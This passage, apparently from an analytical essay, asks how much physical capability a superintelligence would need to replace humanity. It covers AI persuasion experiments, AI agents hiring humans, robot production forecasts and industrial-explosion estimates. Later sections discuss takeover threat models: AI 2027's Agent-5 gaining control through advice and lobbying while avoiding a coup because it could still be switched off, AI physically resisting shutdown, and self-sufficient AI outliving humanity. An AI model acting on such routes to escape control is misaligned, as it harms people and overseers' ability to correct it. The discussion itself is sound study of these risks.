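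Anissimov answers his second question by saying that researchers could run experiments faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones first. He describes a robotic machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds in one cycle, using 23 nanolitres of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. A physicist studying gravity could drop a tiny grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what another would learn from a thousand.

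Choosing better experiments is his best answer to Kelly, because it reduces the time spent waiting. Suppose a project requires twenty rounds of experiments, with a month of thinking and a month of waiting in each. People would finish it in forty months, and a machine that thought instantly would finish it in twenty. If the machine also chose its experiments so well that it needed only two rounds, it would finish in two months.

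Running many experiments at once doesn't make each one finish sooner. If a thousand laboratories test whether a drug helps mice live to the age of three, they will all need about three years to find out. Anissimov imagines a mind that runs ten million times as fast as ours, to which the mouse experiment would seem to last thirty million years.

Anissimov also points to the Second World War, when scientists developed radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and computers within six years. Several of these projects began before the war, but they sped up during it. Anissimov thinks an AI could achieve similar acceleration by copying itself, working tirelessly and spending heavily on research. However, the first cause he lists is military spending, so the example also supports More's point about money.

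Kelly hopes that AI will significantly accelerate discovery, and Anissimov concedes that even the best models need physical tests. They disagree about how much of the wait for experimental results a better mind could avoid. It could probably avoid a great deal of it in chemistry, where reactions are often quick and cheap to repeat, but much less in the study of ageing.

### Prediction and feedback

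In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, examines how much room there is to improve on human judgement. Sotala treats capability as a kind of prediction. In this view, a capable agent learns from a small amount of data which of its actions will best further its goals.

Prediction has real limits because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every $T$ days, then to see $t$ days further ahead with the same accuracy, the forecaster has to reduce the error in the original measurements by a factor of

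$$2^{t/T}$$

If errors double every two days, forecasting twenty days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate. A forecaster needs better instruments to get these and can't get them by thinking harder. Sotala expects similar problems for anyone trying to predict human societies. But he adds that even if there is a limit, humans may be far from it.

He then looks at how people become experts. They practise, find out how well they did, and gradually learn to recognise situations and know what to expect. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. Without knowing why, the lieutenant ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed behind them. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

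A superintelligent adviser on the telephone might have suspected a basement sooner, but only if somebody had mentioned the heat and the quiet. The lieutenant sensed both directly. A thermometer and a microphone could also have detected them, so the adviser would have needed a person or instruments in the room, but not a body of its own.

People also learn much less from experience when they don't find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while parole officers, court judges and personnel selectors performed badly. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon discover their mistakes. Many of the professions that did badly involve judging what people are like or what they will do. This is a bad sign for an AI that has to work through people, although a system that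 talks to millions of them would get far more feedback than any parole officer.

Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence and that nobody can rule out rapid growth in its real-world capabilities, though he does not say such growth is likely.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the proposals and researched them in advance.

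The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political:

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI and tried again, but still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers restricted it to short, slow messages like their own. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied almost immediately. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it delivered. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better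 than the number of accurate claims did.

The AI could produce more arguments than the world champions in the same time, partly because it didn't have to type, so its lead doesn't necessarily mean its arguments were better. People speak much faster than they type, so its lead might be smaller in a spoken debate.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

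This shows that a system with no body can cause people to act by writing to them. But persuading somebody to donate part of a bonus to charity is much easier than persuading an engineer to give an unknown system control of a factory. The participants had also signed up for paid conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI may be unable to reach the people it is trying to persuade, and that strangers rarely give anyone 14 minutes of attention without being paid.

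The AI's effect on people's attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. A system that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to its supporters. Fading matters less if the system needs only one action, such as a donation, which isn't refunded if the donor later loses interest.

Hawking can't use this method on the cat, which wouldn't understand any of his claims, but he can use it on his neighbour, who could put the cat in the carrier herself. The remaining obstacle is that she knows the cat scratches and may not trust him enough to help.

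### Paying people

People can hire others to do physical work without sharing their opinions, as when a customer hires a plumber to mend her sink. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, tries to give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) the same kind of access to human labour. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and an agent searches the profiles and assigns a task. The worker is paid in cryptocurrency once the task is done.

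Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counts more than 11,000 job advertisements on the site, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. It also reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and solved the problem by paying a person to deliver more.

Such successes may be rare. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter offered his services on the site and earned nothing. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* mentions that a $40 request to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done. Landes adds that the site claimed more than 70,000 workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. By March, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) put the number of workers in the hundreds of thousands. Registrations and advertisements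 show that people are curious about the site, but not how much work gets done. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions more ambitious trials, including a laundromat managed by AI.

A hired worker also needs to be able to do the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of skill. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks; some could consult language models, and the others had only the internet. Both groups began with very little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale.

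Of the novices who could use AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people and five. The models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. With so few successes, though, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better. An employer who needs skilled work would normally hire someone already trained, however.

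The trial is still a good reason not to assume that a beginner with a clever adviser can do what a skilled worker does. A beginner may make mistakes that she doesn't notice and so can't describe to the adviser. Written instructions may leave out what experienced people do without thinking.

Hawking could pay a veterinary nurse to catch the cat, which takes only ordinary human strength, a towel and some practice. He needs money, and she has to believe that he will pay. If he is in another city, he also needs a way to check that she has caught the right cat.

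### Operating machines that already exist

A system that can send commands to a machine may not need to persuade or pay anyone to operate it. For example, once the robotic screening machine that Anissimov describes is running, a program could choose what to test next and collect the results. A program can also quickly learn to steer an unfamiliar machine, as Claude did with the robot dog.

But the machine has to exist and be suitable for the job. A screening machine can't repair a bridge, however cleverly a program controls it. Somebody also has to supply it with chemicals and fix it when it breaks.

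The system also needs access to devices, which usually, but not always, requires the owner's permission. Ceglowski complains that people can't even build a secure webcam. He means this as a reason to doubt that we could program a superintelligence to behave ethically, but it also suggests that a superintelligence could find devices to use without permission.

With the right equipment, Hawking could catch the cat from his desk. An automatic feeder could put the cat's meals inside the carrier for a week while he watched through a camera, and a motor could close the door when the cat went in to eat. Somebody would have to install the equipment first, but he would need no strength and no helper on the day. He would also have to wait for the cat to get used to the carrier and become hungry, however intelligent he was.

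### Designing better machines

Ceglowski himself gives a good example of how thinking can produce physical abilities that no animal has. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could be faster. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle directly, but it produced humans, who built one.

Ceglowski also says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. They would know how a chip works but have no mines, pure chemicals or factory. He concludes, much as Grace does, that such abilities belong to a society and not to individual minds.

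The island is a fair comparison for a superintelligence with no outside contacts. One that could send messages would be more like Nvidia's chip designers, who send their designs to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, whose machines make the chips. The designers' physical strength doesn't affect the result. But Nvidia has to pay the manufacturer, wait months for the chips, and find out whether they work as intended.

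A better designer would make fewer mistakes and catch more of them in simulation. Anissimov points out that engineers can now design a massive bridge mostly by calculation, because they know the relevant physics. Nobody can yet design a drug against ageing this way. The prototypes and failed experiments Kelly describes are hardest to avoid in the fields we understand least, which are also the fields where people most hope a superintelligence will help.

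Hawking might design a carrier that looked and smelled like the cat's favourite box, and ask a carpenter to build it. The first version might frighten the cat, which would then be harder to catch. He can only learn what this particular cat dislikes by trying, and each attempt also teaches the cat something. People would presumably also become more careful if they discovered a machine had tricked them.

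### What a stronger body would change

If Hawking had the body of Superman, whichever of these obstacles disappeared would be the bodily ones. He could pick up the cat at once, without calling a neighbour or waiting for a carpenter. Similarly, a superintelligence with a strong body could act where there was no person or machine it could use, and could physically stop somebody from switching it off. For most everyday tasks, however, the strength of an ordinary person would be enough.

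Superhuman strength would not make mice age faster or a hungry cat trust a new carrier sooner. The slow experiments Kelly describes are limited by time, so they would delay a physically strong superintelligence as much as a weak one.

A better body would ease some limits on information, because it could have better senses and handle objects directly. But cameras and other instruments can do some of this too, and having a body doesn't guarantee knowing how to use it. The novices in the laboratory trial all had human hands, yet more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks.

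The cooperation More described depends mainly on trust. A manufacturer wants to know that a customer will pay, and a factory owner wants to know what a system will do with the controls. Greater strength wouldn't reassure either, and might well make them more cautious. A superintelligence that could use force might not need their consent, but it would then have to work without their help.

A body like Superman's would be most useful to a superintelligence if people stopped cooperating with it. A system without a body can hire someone else if one worker refuses an order, but if every worker refuses at once, it has only the machines it already controls.

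## What replacing humanity would require

How much physical ability a superintelligence would need depends on whether it is to replace humans in work, in control or in existence.

### Thinking without lifting

Intelligence alone is enough to take over jobs that people do entirely at a computer. Most goods also require somebody or something to dig, carry, cut and assemble. To see how much this limits a superintelligence, let $C$ be the amount of cognitive work in an economy, $P$ the amount of physical work and $Y$ the output, with $C$ and $P$ both starting at 1. Suppose that

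$$Y = \left[\frac{0.5}{C} + \frac{0.5}{P}\right]^{-1}$$

Output then starts at 1 too. If AI supplies ten times as much thinking while physical work stays the same, output rises to 1.82. A hundred times as much thinking raises it to 1.98, and even an unlimited amount only doubles it, because $Y$ approaches $2P$ as $0.5/C$ approaches zero. Similarly, a better architect can save a building firm's four bricklayers some wasted effort, but once that waste is gone, even a genius architect can't help them finish the wall sooner.

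If ten machines replace each worker, and each machine does half as much as the worker did, $P$ rises to 5 and the limit on output rises to 10, even though every machine is worse at the job than the person it replaced. Replacing each worker with one machine five times as productive as a person would give the same limit. An employer has no reason to prefer the better machine unless it costs less than the ten worse ones.

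Employers can't always divide up physical work, contrary to the model's assumption. Ten slow surgeons can't finish an operation sooner than one fast surgeon, and ten weak robots may not fit round a piano on a narrow staircase. For such jobs a machine would have to be about as good as a person, but rarely better, since people do these jobs now.

Machines could also make up for slowness by working longer hours. A full-time employee works around 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a machine that worked at half the speed without stopping would do more than twice as much in a year. Endurance is probably the physical trait in which a working robot would most easily be superhuman. But an employer could make up for limited endurance by buying more robots, such as twice as many if each had to recharge for half the day.

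### If thinking could replace lifting

The formula assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for physical work. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily an economy can use more of one input in place of another. In the formula above it is 0.5. The general version is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,C^{\rho} + 0.5\,P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

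(When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, this becomes $Y = \sqrt{CP}$.) The table gives the output if AI supplies a million times as much thinking as today:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with today's physical work | Output with five times as much physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,236 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Output has a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is below 1, and raising that ceiling requires more physical work. If the two are perfect substitutes, the robots make almost no difference, and a superintelligence in a data centre could transform the economy by itself.

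Clear thinking can replace some physical work. A clever route planner delivers the same parcels with fewer vans, and a clever engineer builds the same bridge with less steel. But each parcel still has to travel to its address, so further savings probably become harder to find.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu build an economic model on this division. They argue that AI improves at the speed of computer science while physical capital does not. Their intelligence sector contains everything people can do remotely by processing information, as they explain in Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*. If the intelligence and physical sectors depend on each other, the benefit from more AI levels off however fast AI improves, but if they are perfect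 substitutes, output keeps growing. Kording told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" until people move into cyberspace, so he considers the two sectors poor substitutes.

The paper's abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), also predicts that employers will automate intelligence tasks first and people will move into physical jobs, because AI is getting cheaper much faster than physical equipment. Better AI could therefore make human physical labor more valuable for a time. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and later fall.

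The blogger Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that AGI, or whatever one prefers to call it, is already here, yet people still drive to work and live basically the same lives. This is consistent with a low elasticity but is poor evidence for it, because daily life would also look much the same if businesses were slow to adopt AI.

### The last task in twenty

The plateau in Kording and Marinescu's model depends on a fixed amount of physical input. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects AI to remove that limit. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, which could then build more robots.

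Any task that robots can't do seems to weaken Binder's argument, but he replies that displaced workers could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed humans, the people freed from the other 19 could all move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before employers ran out of workers. He thinks someone would probably have automated the last task by then.

Redundant workers can fill the remaining jobs only if they have the skills and can get to the work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this difficulty in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. His examples were climbing telephone poles, threading cables through crawl spaces and working at a particular mine in Chile. An accountant made redundant in Leeds could work at that mine only if she moved to Chile and learned the job.

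Lee also doubts that employers will want a robot that can do everything. A simple arm bolted to the floor may do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, while a person brings it the parts. An economy with many such arms could be very productive and still depend on people.

They disagree less about how good a robot's body has to be. Binder points out that technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. A human brain controlled the hardware in both cases, so he concludes that crude hardware can do skilled work if a good enough mind controls it. This evidence is limited because remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't go, which suggests that it was slow or expensive, and because many amputees had one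 good hand to help the hook.

Lee thinks present-day robots fall well short of the human body in touch, balance and durability. But he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. Neither of them thinks replacing human workers requires better hands than ours.

Cost matters more. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock to replace a worker who costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if we ignore electricity and repairs. A robot half as productive would take twelve weeks and still be an excellent investment for a factory owner.

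To replace humans in work as a whole, a superintelligence would also need very large numbers of machines that are physically skilled enough and cheap enough to do the work.

### How many robots there are

The numbers are still small for the robots that most resemble workers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate the world's output in 2025 and how quickly it had been growing:

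| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds, such as robot dogs | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

A full count of humanoid robots built in 2026 isn't possible yet, but manufacturers would build about 64,000 that year if output kept doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, because the starting numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

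They also looked for the part that would run out first if everybody suddenly wanted robots. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not be a problem, since factories already make them in huge quantities. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid they analysed needs six of them:

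$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

That limit assumes that nobody else gets any planetary reducers. It is still about thirty times 2025 output, and manufacturers could raise it, since making reducers doesn't require anything as difficult as a chip factory. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three or more times as many reducers.

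Factories also take time to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or longer. Denain and Rivière estimate that building 10 million humanoids a year would require 40,000 to 120,000 workers and about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

They then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work by then. They think an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates are for an expansion run by human managers and engineers, and they don't account for robots that build robots.

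Billions of people do physical work. At 10 million robots a year, manufacturers would need a century to build a billion. If output doubled every year from that level, the total would pass a billion in the seventh year, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling continues.

### How fast machines could build machines

Binder estimates the doubling time from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. For example, an aluminium smelter buys electricity and ore, and an aircraft maker buys aluminium. If robots and computers replace all the workers, they become two more products in the tables. Binder can then calculate how fast all the industries together could reproduce themselves if their owners reinvested everything.

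He finds that output could double roughly every year using production methods from 2017. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because an extra factory is useless without workers. If the owners reinvested only half their output, it would double every 20 months.

A more technical account of the calculation, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, gives a central growth rate of 0.788 a year when factories run almost continuously. The doubling time is then

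$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.788} \approx 0.88 \text{ years, or about 10.6 months}$$

If robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run only as intensively as they do now, output doubles in just over two years. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months after allowing for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production.

These rates apply to an economy that consists mostly of machinery, metal and construction. Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services, such as yoghurt and haircuts, but few autonomous robots. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

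Binder's arithmetic makes it hard to argue that fast growth is physically impossible, but all of it assumes that AI can do every job an industrial economy needs. *Part 1* acknowledges this and says that an economist who predicts slow growth is really predicting that full automation won't happen.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought reached a similar figure in 2025. They expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then take over and reproduce themselves about once a year at first. Very small machines might eventually reproduce themselves in days or weeks, though Davidson and Hadshar consider this highly uncertain.

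AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, puts dates on a similar story. In 2028, a superintelligence called Agent-5 manages special economic zones in the United States and instructs construction workers through their phones and glasses. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. The zones would double in about a year on their own, but trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

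One reason Kokotajlo and his colleagues give for a one-year doubling time is that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is only a loose guide, since cars can't build more cars, and the factory relies on mines, steelworks and parts suppliers that it doesn't produce. Binder's estimate is better evidence because his tables include those suppliers.

AI 2027 has robot production reaching a million a month, or 12 million a year, two years before the date at which Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids plausible. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AI 2027 counts robots of several kinds. But much of the gap comes from its assumption that a superintelligence would design the factories and supervise every worker. The laboratory trial in which novices gained little from AI advice gives reason to doubt that better supervision would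 save so much time.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo nevertheless suggested something similar as a stage before superintelligences control robots directly. During that stage, bricklayers would still have their jobs after managers had lost theirs.

Lee expects all of this to take much longer. Even after somebody builds a prototype humanoid with every physical ability a person has, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Some six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

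The first two rows of this table concern the yearly output of robots, and the others concern a whole automated economy:

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, recent trend | Humanoid output grows as it did from 2022 to 2025 | 6 months |
| Denain and Rivière, sudden demand | Human managers; growth speeds up as in past emergencies | 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds, 10 to 16 for arms, drones and wheeled robots |
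| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots build robots with current physical technology | About a year at first |
| AI 2027 | A superintelligence manages the zones | About a year, or less with outside trade |
| Binder | AI does all human work; US methods of 2017; full reinvestment | About a year |
| *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* | As above, with faster methods of production | 4 to 8 months |

### Control, and the case of the bacteria

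Franklin Roosevelt could not walk unaided when he led the United States through most of the Second World War. He didn't need physical strength, because millions of able-bodied people carried out his orders. A superintelligence could control events in the same way if people obeyed it or always took its advice.

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would end up in control at all. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which humans regard their own dominance as important. The Dominant AI hypothesis is that such systems will emerge within a few decades. Nielsen was willing to assume that machines would become more intelligent than people in that time, but he called the further step to dominance highly questionable. He suggested that very intelligent beings may have neither the inclination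 nor the capacity to run everyone else's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

Nielsen's best example is bacteria. Humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, because they mostly succeed at different things. Superintelligent machines might likewise dominate some niche that humans hardly occupy, and leave us in charge of the rest. He called this "Limited AI". People might even exploit such machines, as we exploit the *Penicillium* fungus for its antibiotic, though the fungus can also be seen as exploiting us.

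Bacteria show that a population can flourish through numbers and rapid reproduction, without intelligence. According to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues, bacteria contain over a thousand times as much carbon as all living humans. But they haven't taken control of our future in the sense that matters here, since they don't make our decisions.

The comparison is also less comforting than it looks, because a separate niche protects the weaker party only while the stronger one has no use for what is in it. Humans leave most bacteria alone because we want nothing from them, but we kill them when they infect a wound. AI systems already compete with people for electricity and land.

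In AI 2027, humans lose control without a fight. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and lobbies, until the authorities almost always do what it recommends. December 2027, before the robot factories exist, is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Kokotajlo and his colleagues avoid assuming that Agent-5 can talk anybody into anything. They say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

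The scenario shows that a bodiless system could conceivably gain control, but not how likely that is. It depends on officials continuing to trust the system and on monitoring failing. Agent-5 also avoids an open coup at first, because people could probably still switch it off. Another contributor to the 1998 discussion expected this weakness to last. He wrote that anyone who raced ahead of humanity would still have to protect their physical needs from "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity", and could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else.

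A superintelligence might also have rivals. In the same discussion, Anders Sandberg recalled that the United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from building them. He thought superintelligence would similarly emerge among competing groups, with plenty of earlier prototypes.

Intelligence may therefore be enough for control if humans help. To keep control over people who had stopped helping, a system would need machines that could do their work and resist their attempts to shut it down. Binder makes the same point about governments, arguing that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them, and that full automation would remove that power.

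Machines would not need to be superhuman to replace humanity either. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered us, held more resources and coordinated against us.

### A machine population without people

A virus could, in principle, wipe out humanity, so machines wouldn't need any particular physical ability to do it. But machines that depended on people would not last long without them, and a superintelligence that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

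In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than AGI. A self-sufficient population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. If everyone died of a plague, it would keep its power stations running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. In the debate with Lee, Cotra says that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to carry out human extinction. But only systems that intend to outlast humans would need it. A system that miscalculated, or had no interest in its own survival, could destroy humanity and then stop running when the power failed.

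The electricity supply would limit how quickly such a population could grow. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because power stations take so long to make up for the resources that go into them. Oil would run short once the economy had grown several times over. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would double in closer to two years than one.

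Chip-making may be harder for machines to take over because much of the knowledge isn't written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the equipment and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Like the Yandruwandha method of preparing nardoo, this knowledge exists mainly in what people do. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on it because chips are so profitable, and that a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

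One reader of *Part 1* raised a related objection, expecting the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. The reply was that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to slow growth much, with the caveat that the tables might hide the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry. Another reader asked whether older, coarser chips might be much easier to make in quantity. A machine population that was in no hurry could perhaps manage with those.

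Whether a robot population can last depends on repair. Human bodies work for decades and heal their own cuts. At Binder's prices, a new robot costs the same as 1,000 hours of human labour. If it wears out beyond repair after a week of continuous use, it has done only 168 hours of work, less than a fifth of what its replacement costs, and a population of such robots would shrink. If only an elbow motor fails, and another robot can replace it cheaply, the same robot might be good enough. Durability is therefore a physical trait that machines would need, but they wouldn't need more of it than we have.

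Mining accounts for about 1 per cent of economic output. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, the equipment needed to extract copper, nickel, lead and zinc would become two or three times as expensive over the first few doublings as the best ores ran out. This would slow growth by about 0.02 a year, lengthening a doubling time of 10.6 months by roughly a week. But an industry with a small share of output can still be indispensable, and every mine needs a person or machine on site when a conveyor jams.

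A population of machines that outlasted humanity would need adequate physical skill in a great many trades. In 1998 Sandberg wondered how small a group could keep developing technology indefinitely, and guessed that it would be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain from mine to data centre and track how that number falls. She points out that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people whom the system had coerced or won over might be enough. Lee thinks that even with millions of robots, a modern economy would need far more than thousands of people.

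Cotra also suggests a route that doesn't need humanoid robots. A superintelligence might direct people and robots in a laboratory to make tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. These machines would be closer to Nielsen's bacteria than to Superman. Lee thinks this kind of technology could take decades to develop, even with very capable AI.

In January 2026 Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI was plausible within five to ten years. In the debate, she put the chance of it arriving within ten years at more than half. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen. They largely agree about what would change their minds. Lee would expect it sooner if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands still worked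 poorly. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years.
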